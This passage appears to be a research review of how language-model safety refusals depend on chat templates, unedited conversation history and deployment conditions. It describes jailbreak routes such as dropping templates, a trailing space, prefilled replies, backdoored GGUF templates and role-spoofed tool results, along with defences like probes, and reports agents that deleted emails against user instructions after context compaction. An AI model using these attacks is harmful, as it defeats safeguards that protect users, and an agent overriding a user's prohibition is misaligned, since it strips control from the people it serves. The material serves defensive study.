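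Shallow alignment is therefore best read as a finding about how developers trained chat models up to about 2024. It confirms that optimization can find a shortcut, and the newer methods show that changing the training changes the solution. Even a deep refusal could depend on the template or system prompt, because depth describes how far into the reply the safety training has an effect, and the template and system prompt come before the reply.

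### A single direction for refusal

A second line of research examines a model's activations before it writes anything. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer of the model, and a direction is a particular pattern of change across such a list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as a candidate for the direction that mediates refusal.

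Researchers tested whether a candidate direction in a model's activations causes refusal. They erased or added the direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. The direction is therefore a cause of refusal in these models.

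"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" takes activations only at the template tokens that follow the user's message, on the assumption that the model prepares its response there. This choice matters for deployment assumptions, but finding a single direction that carries the refusal doesn't by itself show that refusal depends on the template. A model could in principle activate the same direction under any template.

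The study's own results hint that refusal doesn't depend on the direction alone. With the direction removed from the weights, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests under its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. The system prompt evidently still prevented many harmful answers in Llama but made little difference in Qwen. The Llama prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen prompt is minimal, but Arditi and colleagues found that the wording alone didn't seem to explain the gap.

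Later research has supported the basic finding but shown that refusal is more complicated. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many different directions can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness readable at the user's message and refusal at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still encodes the request as harmful. The low-resource language results described earlier fit this pattern.

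Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 sets of requests that called for different kinds of refusal, including harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. Each set gave its own direction. The typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

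The claim that a single signal controls safety refusals has held up fairly well in small and medium-sized open models. This makes it more plausible that refusals depend on training conditions, because if one signal largely decides whether a model refuses, any condition that weakens it can affect refusals on every topic at once.

### Safety mechanisms anchored in the template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's decision to refuse relies on the template region, the fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. They studied six chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with two to nine billion parameters. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens, so that length couldn't explain any difference.

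They first examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens when it processes a new one. On harmful requests, attention tended to move from the user's message to the template region. In one part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, attention focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request and on the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

Attention only shows where information might come from, so they also tested the effect of changing that information. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced the information stored at one set of tokens with the information from the matching harmless request and left the other tokens alone. They then measured how far the model moved towards complying. Replacing the information at the template tokens in only a few attention heads moved the model a long way towards complying. Replacing the information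 at the user's message had little effect, even though the message is the only part that differs between the two requests.

Measuring full replies for every intervention would have been slow, so this experiment instead used a simple classifier that predicts compliance from the model's final activations. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. In a further experiment with full replies, interfering with the template region alone raised the attack success rate to match or exceed those of three established jailbreak methods.

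On a less worrying reading of these results, refusals depend on having some tokens just before the reply, which nearly every deployment provides, and the particular template matters little. The template tokens are the last ones before the reply, and by then the model has had to collect whatever it needs from the message. Different tokens in the same place might collect it equally well. Leong and colleagues changed the information held at the template tokens but not the template itself, so we can't tell from their experiments which reading is right.

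They did show that the anchoring is not fixed. Classifiers that detected harm at the template tokens also worked on the first 50 tokens of a reply. Using them to strengthen the harm signal whenever a reply turned harmful cut one automated attack's success rate from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2-9B, and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a wider range of models by inserting the template's assistant label and reading the activations there. It similarly found that this made harm easier to detect as a reply grew.

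### When refusals carry over

However, refusals often persist when conditions change. As noted earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 handled the great majority of harmful requests safely even without a system prompt, and the leading closed models kept refusing in languages with little training text. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers trained on those conditions or the refusals generalized to them.

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids that uncertainty because the researchers did the safety training themselves. They trained Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models on one dataset, and the models became safer on all four of the other datasets they tested. They then copied the activity of about 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, from each safety-trained model into the same model before safety training. On their main test set, this recovered all of the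 improvement in safety for Llama-2, about 97% for Mistral and about 81% for Gemma. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

The transfer was incomplete. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the scores imply a recovery of about 71–82%, depending on the model. These tests varied the requests but ran the model in much the same way, so they show that refusals generalize across topics and phrasings but don't show whether they generalize across templates or system prompts.

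If safety depended on one stable set of weights, a developer could hope to protect that set and keep the refusals in any configuration. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for finding such a set, though not the one from Chen and colleagues. They ran each method on ten safety datasets and measured the overlap, meaning the share of selected components that all ten runs had in common. The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and it fell below 0.4 once they removed components that the model also needs for ordinary requests. They couldn't reproduce one of the methods. Current methods don't find the same set each time, although requiring agreement among ten runs is a demanding standard.

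The evidence is mixed for models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a result by Plaut that agents keep their safety training through later training for helpfulness, but it starts from the hypothesis that safety in chat doesn't fully transfer to agents.

The toy model allows either outcome. If the template feature is small, removing the template lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 92%, a change a tester might never notice. If the feature is large, the rate falls to 8%. The premises explain why a developer should check, but only measurement can show which row of the table the developer's model resembles.

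### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models provide a way to test whether shallow alignment depends on where a token appears in the reply or on when the model produces it. An ordinary model produces the first tokens of a reply first, so position and timing can't be separated. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, a few at a time and in any order, so the first tokens of the reply need not be the first ones it produces.

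Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, each in a base version and a chat version. When the chat versions refused, words such as "sorry" appeared as the leading candidates mostly within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. To test each factor, the researchers fixed a short phrase in the reply before generation began, and varied how far into a 128-token reply it stood. The base models received a refusal phrase and the chat models a compliant one. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers:

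| Model and phrase | No phrase | At 1% | At 12.5% | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA chat, compliant | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream chat, compliant | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Every effect is strongest at the start of the reply, but phrases placed later can also have an effect. In LLaDA's chat version, a phrase three-quarters of the way through still raised the harmful-answer rate from 1.3% to 29.7%, and in Dream's base version, a refusal phrase halfway through lowered it from 66.5% to 48.6%. Only Dream's chat version changed little when the phrase was in the second half. Some of the drop in the base models may also come from the grading, because an automated judge could rate a reply as less harmful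 if it contains a refusal. Both models are small, and Wang and colleagues caution that newer designs may behave differently.

In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies, a refusal word was the leading candidate for some blank during generation, but the model wrote it in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 98% in the safe replies. The rule that decides which blanks to fill first therefore affects whether the model refuses. When Wang and colleagues changed that rule to lock in persistent refusal words early, without changing the weights, the harmful-answer rate on HarmBench fell from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.25% for Dream. LLaDA did slightly worse on another test set, where its rate rose from 1.28% to 1.60%. Ordinary chat models have no such rule, so a developer who reused their list of candidate assumptions for a diffusion model would miss the one about fill order.

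## The assumption of a fixed chat template

The toy model showed that refusals may depend heavily on the chat template or hardly at all. Researchers have since 2024 measured this in real models, and the results vary widely with the model and with how the template changes. The assumption has two parts:

1. Every request reaches the model in the token pattern that the developer used in safety training.
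2. Only the developer's software writes the control tokens, meaning the special tokens and role labels that mark who is speaking.

Someone who runs downloaded weights may leave out the chat template or apply another model's. A programmer may add an extra character by mistake. A third party may also alter the template before passing the model on. Testers can measure the effect of a missing template or an extra character by sending the same requests with the correct template and with the error. A model with an altered template may behave normally in such a test, so someone has to read the template.

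### Missing and wrong templates

In *ChatBug*, their 2024 study, Jiang and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to eight models, first in the usual way and then with a changed template. They either removed every control token or swapped in another template: OpenAI's ChatML format or the plainer one that the open model Vicuna uses. The table gives the percentage of replies that a judge model rated harmful:

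| Model | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | (its own) |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | not tested | 77.7 |

The other three models were Google's Gemini Pro and two versions of Claude. Their interfaces did not let the researchers change the template, so this breach was impossible on those models. *ChatBug* also covers attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply, which those interfaces did allow, but these change the conversation history, not the template. GPT-3.5 was also a closed model, yet it had the highest rate of all without its template, so keeping the weights private doesn't help if the interface lets users choose the format.

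Leong and colleagues left open whether refusals need one particular template or just some tokens in the right place. The columns for swapped templates help answer this. For the two Llama models, almost any template seems to be enough. Mistral even gave fewer harmful answers under the other models' templates than under its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety transfers between templates, but Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did about as badly with the wrong template as with none.

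Grading is harder when the template is missing, because a model may produce text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. Without control tokens, phrase matching counted 90.6% of Vicuna's replies as harmful, more than twice the judge's figure. Judges can also misgrade such text. *ASCII Attack* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the template's effect on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 640 pairs of replies. With the template, 0.3% of the replies were broken text. Without it, three-quarters were, and the judges scored much of that text as unsafe, so the data gave no estimate of the template's effect on harmful answers. Testers need to screen out broken text before they grade replies.

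Newer safety training can still tie refusals to the template. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, trained three small reasoning models to handle harmful requests safely, using supervised fine-tuning and, separately, reinforcement learning. They then tested each model with and without its template on three sets of harmful requests. The table shows how far the share of safe replies fell without the template, in percentage points:

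| Model | Before this training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

In the two DeepSeek models, nearly all of the gap between results with and without the template came from the safety training. This is what one would expect if a condition that never varies in training becomes part of what triggers a refusal. Qwen3-4B already had a large gap before safety training and kept it. Most of the improvement still carried over to prompts without the template. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning raised the average share of safe replies from 46.4% to 90.2% with the template and from 45.2% to 77.4% without it, a gain about three-quarters as large.

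### Small slips in the format

Lin and colleagues discovered the effect of a trailing space by accident, when an error in another experiment put a single space after Vicuna's template. They then tested the space on eight families of open models, sending each model 100 harmful requests and counting every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. The rate of harmful replies rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna-7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM-6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. Falcon-7B was already at 73% and rose to 84%. Llama-3-8B rose from 0% to 3%, and Llama-2-7B stayed at 0%. A hand check of 80 replies agreed with the phrase matching in 74 cases, so grading errors can't explain the largest increases.

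The cause seems to be the tokenizer. It usually merges a space with the next word, so a space on its own is a rare token. In 10,000 samples of web text, Lin and colleagues found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. With the extra space, the affected models tended to start their replies with a number, as if beginning a list, and none did so without it. A reply that starts this way has already got past the first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training.

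Leaving out part of a template can be worse than leaving out all of it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, removed parts of the template from three small chat models and measured the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench:

| Model | Full template | No sequence or turn markers | No role labels | No template |
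|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |

Gemma and Qwen gave more harmful answers with a template that lacked role labels than with no template. A developer who tests only the full template and no template could therefore miss the worst case.

Such mistakes are easy to make when the correct template is hard to find. Five of the eight models in Lin and colleagues' study had a template in their Hugging Face upload, but only Llama 3 and ChatGLM also had a paper describing it. MPT had neither a template in its upload nor a paper describing one.

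### Further training on harmless data

Companies often train a finished chat model further, to specialise it or to make a smaller model better at following instructions. This can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless, and the format of that data affects how much they weaken.

Budathoki and colleagues studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. They used three pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with teachers of seven to nine billion parameters and students of two or three billion. The students had already learned to refuse. The new data was a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and the loss was

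L = ½ · L_reference + ½ · L_teacher,

where the first term rewards the written answer and the second rewards agreement with the teacher. One version of each student trained in the chat template, and another trained on the same text without control tokens. Budathoki and colleagues then tested all of them in the chat template, so only the training format differed. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers:

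| Student | Test set | Before distillation | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| LLaMA | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Training in the chat template was worse in every row. The models had learned to refuse in that format, and Budathoki and colleagues suggest that thousands of helpful replies in it may overwrite the link between the template and refusing. The models' activations fit this account. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had a similarity to the original one of 0.97–0.99 after training without the template, compared with 0.53–0.75 after training with it.

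A more mundane explanation is that training in one format has little effect, good or bad, on behaviour in another. Usefulness showed the same pattern. Gemma's score for following instructions, based on overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template but only to 23.6 without it. Budathoki and colleagues reply that a less useful model isn't always safer, and point to a LLaMA student that scored lower on usefulness than another model but gave more harmful answers. That comparison is weak because one of the two models was distilled and the other was fine-tuned without a teacher.

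Their own test without the template favours the more mundane explanation. When tested on SORRY-Bench with the chat template, the LLaMA student trained without it gave 27.4% harmful answers, barely more than the original model's 26.7%. When tested without the template, the student gave 50.6% and the original model 35.2%. In five of the six combinations of student and test set, training without the template did more damage outside the chat template than inside it. A company that followed this method and tested only in the chat template would overestimate how much safety its model had kept.

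The teacher's format also mattered. Gemma reached 51.4% on SORRY-Bench with both models in the chat template, 18.3% with only the student in it, and 16.9% with only the teacher in it. Budathoki and colleagues call the student's format the main driver, but these results suggest that the combination is what matters. Putting half the examples in the chat template was a partial remedy, giving Gemma a rate of 38.9% and a usefulness score of 29.6, close to the maximum. The experiments cover one harmless dataset, small students and a form of training that updates only a few added weights, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models.

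Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, had found a similar pattern in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. Their term "prompt template" includes any safety instructions before the user's message, which are part of what is called the system prompt here. With the safety instructions in both training and use, the model solved 33.5% of the maths problems and gave harmful answers to 18.1% of the requests, up from 0% before fine-tuning. When they left the instructions out of training and added them afterwards, it solved 30.0% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 1.1% of the requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change cut harmful answers from 27.0% to 4.5% and barely affected maths performance.

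Adding 2,483 examples of safe replies to the training data nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests. But on 100 requests that began like maths problems and ended with something harmful, the model still gave harmful answers 12% of the time when the safety instructions were included in both training and use, compared with 4% when they were included only in use.

Using a different chat template from the one used in training doesn't protect a model by itself. When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama in a plain chat template, it gave harmful answers 11.0% of the time in that template and 20.5% of the time in a different one without the safety instructions. The protection came from adding a safety cue that was absent from fine-tuning. Both studies resemble the inoculation experiments, in which models showed a trait mainly under the prompt used in training, except that here the trait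 is a readiness to comply. A company that fine-tunes a chat model should therefore test it in both the training format and the one it plans to use.

### Templates as programs

In most downloaded models, the template is a short program. GGUF, a common file format for compressed open models, stores it alongside the weights, and the software that runs the model executes it on every call to turn messages into tokens. It can contain conditions and loops, which developers need for ordinary tasks such as formatting tool calls. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,130 different templates among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

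Developers typically release full-precision weights, and community members often produce the compressed GGUF files that people run. Someone who downloads one of these files may therefore get a template and weights that both differ from the developer's. The files carry no signature or record of origin to show that the template matches the original.

Fogel and colleagues altered the chat templates of 18 models from seven families without changing the weights. Average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on inputs containing a chosen trigger, and they measured no decline on other inputs. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the files, because the scans look for malicious code and a template is plain text. These tests did not measure refusals, but a template that adds hidden instructions could presumably affect those as well.

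Comparing harmful-answer rates won't reveal such a template unless the test requests happen to contain the trigger. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the template in a file, line by line, with the one the original developer published. The check is easy to run but produces false alarms, since many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. It also misses templates stored elsewhere. The copy of Gemma 4 in *ASCII Attack* contained only a placeholder that passed the prompt through unchanged, and the program running the model supplied the real template, so someone would have to check that program too.

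The same mechanism can add protection. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, published by Pillar Security, where some of the researchers work, describes a safety-oriented template that strips role markers out of the user's text. In Fogel and colleagues' test, combining this kind of template with a safety-oriented system prompt raised refusals of malicious prompts by an average of 12.5%, and no model refused any of the benign prompts. However, the benign prompts came from SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, so refusals were unlikely anyway. The test also covered only one model per family. Such a template may be useful to a company that runs an open model for its own customers, but anyone who downloads the model file can remove the template.

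### Enforcing the template

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can apply the template itself and refuse raw token sequences. This deals with missing templates, stray characters and altered files. The tokenizer can also protect the control tokens by splitting any user text that looks like one into ordinary tokens. Only the provider's software can then write a control token, as the second part of the assumption requires.

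The model may still misidentify who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when the style of a passage conflicted with its role label in a harmless conversation about growing tomatoes, models' activations matched the style rather than the label. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models use both style and structure to identify the speaker, including structure that only resembles the real template. In its tests, models working as agents read tool results containing text that imitated a user's message. Claude Opus 5 followed the planted instructions 29.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% when the user actually gave them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 22.0% and 34.8%.

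Edelman and colleagues compared each model with itself and did not count it as a failure when a model declined something it would also have declined from a user, so these figures do not mean that the models lost their refusals. The tests also did not filter the planted text, as some real tools would. But the figures show why enforcing the tokens only partly enforces the assumption. In ordinary training data, style, apparent structure and genuine control tokens all indicate the same speaker, so a model can rely on any of them, much as the toy classifier could rely on either of its two features. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitated style, it remained vulnerable to imitated structure.

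### Training without the template

Enforcing the template on a server doesn't protect downloaded weights, so their protection has to come from training. Jiang and colleagues tried adversarial training on Vicuna, adding examples with missing templates and prefilled reply openings to its fine-tuning data. After five passes through the data, the harmful-answer rate without control tokens fell from 40.4% to 2.6%, but the rate under ChatML was still 33.3%. After 20 passes, both rates were 0%. The training and test examples came from the same set of requests, so the rates might be higher on new requests.

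The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of ten, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues consider this a significant loss, roughly the difference between a large Llama 2 model and a small one at the time. The alternatives lowered the score by about as much and protected the model less. With a safety reminder in the system prompt, the score fell to 6.07, and 16.3% of answers to prompts without control tokens were harmful. With a safety-oriented decoding method, the score fell to 5.93, and 55.0% of those answers were harmful, more than with no defence.

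*DeShortcut-Align* suggests that the downside depends on the method. During training, Liu and colleagues also run the model with its attention to the template blocked and train it to give the same safe reply. This is similar to the last row of the toy model's table, where some examples lacked the template. They also train on harmless requests that contain alarming words, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse based on keywords instead. With reinforcement learning, the gap between testing with and without the template was 3.6, 3.7 and 5.4 points for the three models, compared with 6.5, 11.7 and 13.5 under standard training. Average over-refusal in the 7B model fell from 74% to 31%, and all three models scored higher on reasoning tests than after standard reinforcement learning.

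Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the harmless requests, the 7B model's gap was even smaller, at 2.6 points, but over-refusal stayed at 70%. The method also slightly reduced the share of safe replies in the reference configuration, from 99.9% to 97.1%. A developer who tested only with the template would see that drop but not the smaller gap. The supervised version was less reliable. It cut the 7B model's gap from 12.8 to 3.6 points but Qwen3-4B's only from 15.8 to 12.9, so a developer who trains this way still has to test without the template.

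## The assumption of an unedited conversation history

Even when the chat template is correct, the text inside it may not be what the speakers wrote. Safety training also assumes that the model wrote the words marked as its own and that the record of the conversation is complete. Prefill, in which someone else supplies the opening words of the model's reply, breaks the first assumption. Software can break the second by shortening or removing earlier messages, or through compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

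The first condition needs a small qualification, because people write many of the replies used in supervised fine-tuning. But they write what a well-behaved model would write, so these replies rarely start by agreeing to help with something harmful.

### Why a supplied opening has so much effect

A reply to a harmful request can open in many ways. For a request x, the probability of a harmful answer is an average over these openings,

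Pr(harmful | x) = Σ p(o | x) · Pr(harmful | x, o), summed over every possible opening o,

where p(o | x) is the probability that the model itself starts with o. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and never gives a harmful answer after doing so. In the other 1% of cases it opens by agreeing, and then it gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. The total is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%, so a release test would find almost no harmful answers. If someone supplies the agreeing opening, the model no longer chooses how to start, and the rate is 80%.

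The model can't correct for this, because nothing in its input records which tokens it chose and which someone else supplied. A prefill also skips the first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found that prefills could elicit harmful answers from all of them. Their main test set has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried each request 115 times with various prefills and 115 times without, and counted it as answered if two automated graders both rated any reply as seriously harmful. With prefills, the share of requests answered approached 100% for nearly all of the recent large models. Some models answered many requests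 even without prefills, such as DeepSeek-R1, which answered 83%. These figures measure how often a persistent attacker could succeed, so they are higher than the single-try rate R(c).

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Some reasoning models resisted better. Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 75% of the requests, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 25% in one setting but nearly all in another. Several reasoning models produced the harmful text in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks. That is fair for downloaded weights, where the user can read everything the model writes, but it would overstate the risk in an app that hides the reasoning.

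### Checking a reply while the model writes it

One defence is to look for harm partway through a reply, however the reply began. *Any-Depth Alignment* does this with the assistant label, the part of the template that comes just before a reply. At regular intervals, software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished reply, adds the label as if a new turn were starting, and runs the model on the copy. The original reply continues unless the check finds harm. The paper tests two versions:

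- **Rethinking:** The model writes up to 20 tokens after the label. If they contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal to the user and stops the original reply.
- **Probe:** The model writes nothing. A logistic classifier, the same kind as in the toy model, takes the activations at the label and estimates whether the text so far is harmful.

The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each reply. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on conversations outside the training set. Readings from the last token of the reply itself were less accurate.

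In Llama-3.1-8B, the label also gave a much clearer signal than a line break inserted in the same place. The template's particular tokens therefore seem to matter as well as their position, at least for detecting harm in this model.

To test the defence, the researchers needed long harmful openings, which well-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and used the beginnings of its replies as prefills. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token harmful opening. The last column covers XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

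| Defence | Harmful replies refused or stopped, four test sets (%) | Harmless requests refused or flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3 | 14.0 |
| Training on replies that turn into refusals | 47.0–61.3 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95.0–99.2 | 20.6 |
| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 4) | 91.0–94.9 | 1.3 |
| Separate classifier (Granite Guardian 3.3) | 95.6–99.6 | 8.6 |
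| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6 | 6.2 |
| Probe | 99.7–100 | 0.4 |

The second row shows the method from Qi and colleagues, which worked well against five-token openings but helps much less here. *Any-Depth Alignment* argues that such training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 supplied tokens. With the rethinking version, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

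The last column makes the added checks look better than they are. It includes only what each check flags, so Gemma's own refusals (14.0% on this set) would presumably add to the total. The separate classifiers also stopped most of the harmful replies, so the probe's advantage in detection is fairly small.

The probe's advantage in speed and memory is larger. A separate classifier has to process the whole reply, which for 10,000 tokens takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB of memory. The probe reuses computation the model has already done, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 MB, roughly what writing one more token takes. Checking every 25 tokens would add about 4% to the writing time.

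The probe also kept working after further training. In the model trained on replies that turn into refusals, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on harmful replies instead, the probe caught about 90%.

The user may still see a few harmful tokens before a check stops the reply. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which some hosted services don't provide. Anyone running downloaded weights can turn it off, so it does little for the open-weight models that Struppek and colleagues tested when people run them at home. It would be more useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers and wants to keep prefill for ordinary uses. The company would also get some protection against jailbreaks, since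 the probe cut the average success rate of four jailbreak methods on Gemma from over 50% to 2%.

### Withdrawing prefill from the interface

A company that controls the interface can also reject prefills. In 2025, Anthropic still recommended them to programmers for getting a particular data format or keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefills didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

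Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilling, a change Anthropic announced in a single sentence of its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) on 5 February. Neither the notes nor the footnote about the change in the model's system card gives a reason. Sonnet 4.6 also rejects prefills, and according to the October notes, they can cause an error on Haiku 5.5.

Safety may have been the motive, but there are other possible explanations. Prefill already conflicted with extended thinking, and programmers needed it less. A week earlier, Anthropic had finished testing structured outputs, a feature that guarantees a data format.

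The block applies only to an unfinished turn at the end of the conversation. A programmer can still send a complete earlier turn that Claude never wrote, which Anthropic describes as the less powerful technique. Anthropic tests how Claude handles such turns in an automated audit, in which another model inserts harmful turns in Claude's voice and a grader scores what Claude does next.

The auditing model can still supply unfinished turns, because they help to draw out information about the model being audited. But Anthropic tells the grader that behaviour after such a prefill shows no opportunity for real misuse and should not count towards many of the scores. This is reasonable while these prefills are blocked, but it makes those scores depend on the block. They would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour if someone stole the weights and ran them elsewhere.

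Programmers can also break the condition by accident. *Bug*, a Google forum post by a user of the coding tool Antigravity, describes sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that ran normally for several turns and then failed with a prefill error. The user suspected that the tool had left one of the model's own messages at the end of the history. A model that accepted prefills would probably have continued from that message without an error, and nobody would have noticed the fault.

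Anthropic does give a reason for a related restriction, the server's check for edits when a programmer sends back sealed thinking blocks. *Preserved thinking* says the check is meant to prevent distillation, which here means using Claude's output to train another company's model without permission. A user who edited earlier messages could get Claude to print the reasoning that the seal was supposed to hide.

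The check was not designed to protect refusals, and it doesn't guarantee a complete history. A programmer can have the server drop the affected blocks, and it will then accept the edited conversation. Anthropic expects that programmers will most often have to change their software because of compaction, which edits the history for ordinary reasons.

### How a summary loses a rule

Anthropic launched a compaction feature for its API on the day it withdrew prefill. Other companies and many open tools have similar features, because an agent working for hours produces more text than a model can process at once. In an invented example of how compaction can go wrong, a user asks an agent to find duplicates among 3,000 old photos and not to delete anything until the user has seen the list.

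1. The agent examines the photos, and the software adds each result to the history.
2. When the history reaches a set share of the model's limit, such as 80% of 128,000 tokens, the software pauses the task.
3. The software asks a model to summarise the work so far. The summary explains that the goal is to clear out duplicates, that the agent has checked 2,100 photos and found 340 duplicates, and that 900 photos remain.
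4. The software replaces the old messages with this summary.
5. The user writes "carry on". The agent checks the remaining photos and deletes the duplicates.

The summary describes the progress correctly, but it leaves out the prohibition. If H is the full history, C(H) the summary and r the user's latest message, the model now computes p(· | C(H), r) instead of p(· | H, r).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar test in August, prompted by a real incident. In February, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, had described an agent that began deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues told an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue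 but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) shows more directly that the missing rule causes the violations. Chen gave seven models a rule, some ordinary work and then a request that broke the rule. A program checked the resulting action, such as the address on an email, so the main results did not depend on a judge model. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After compaction, the average violation rate rose to 30%, with models ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When the models had never been given a rule, they took the same actions 47% of the time.

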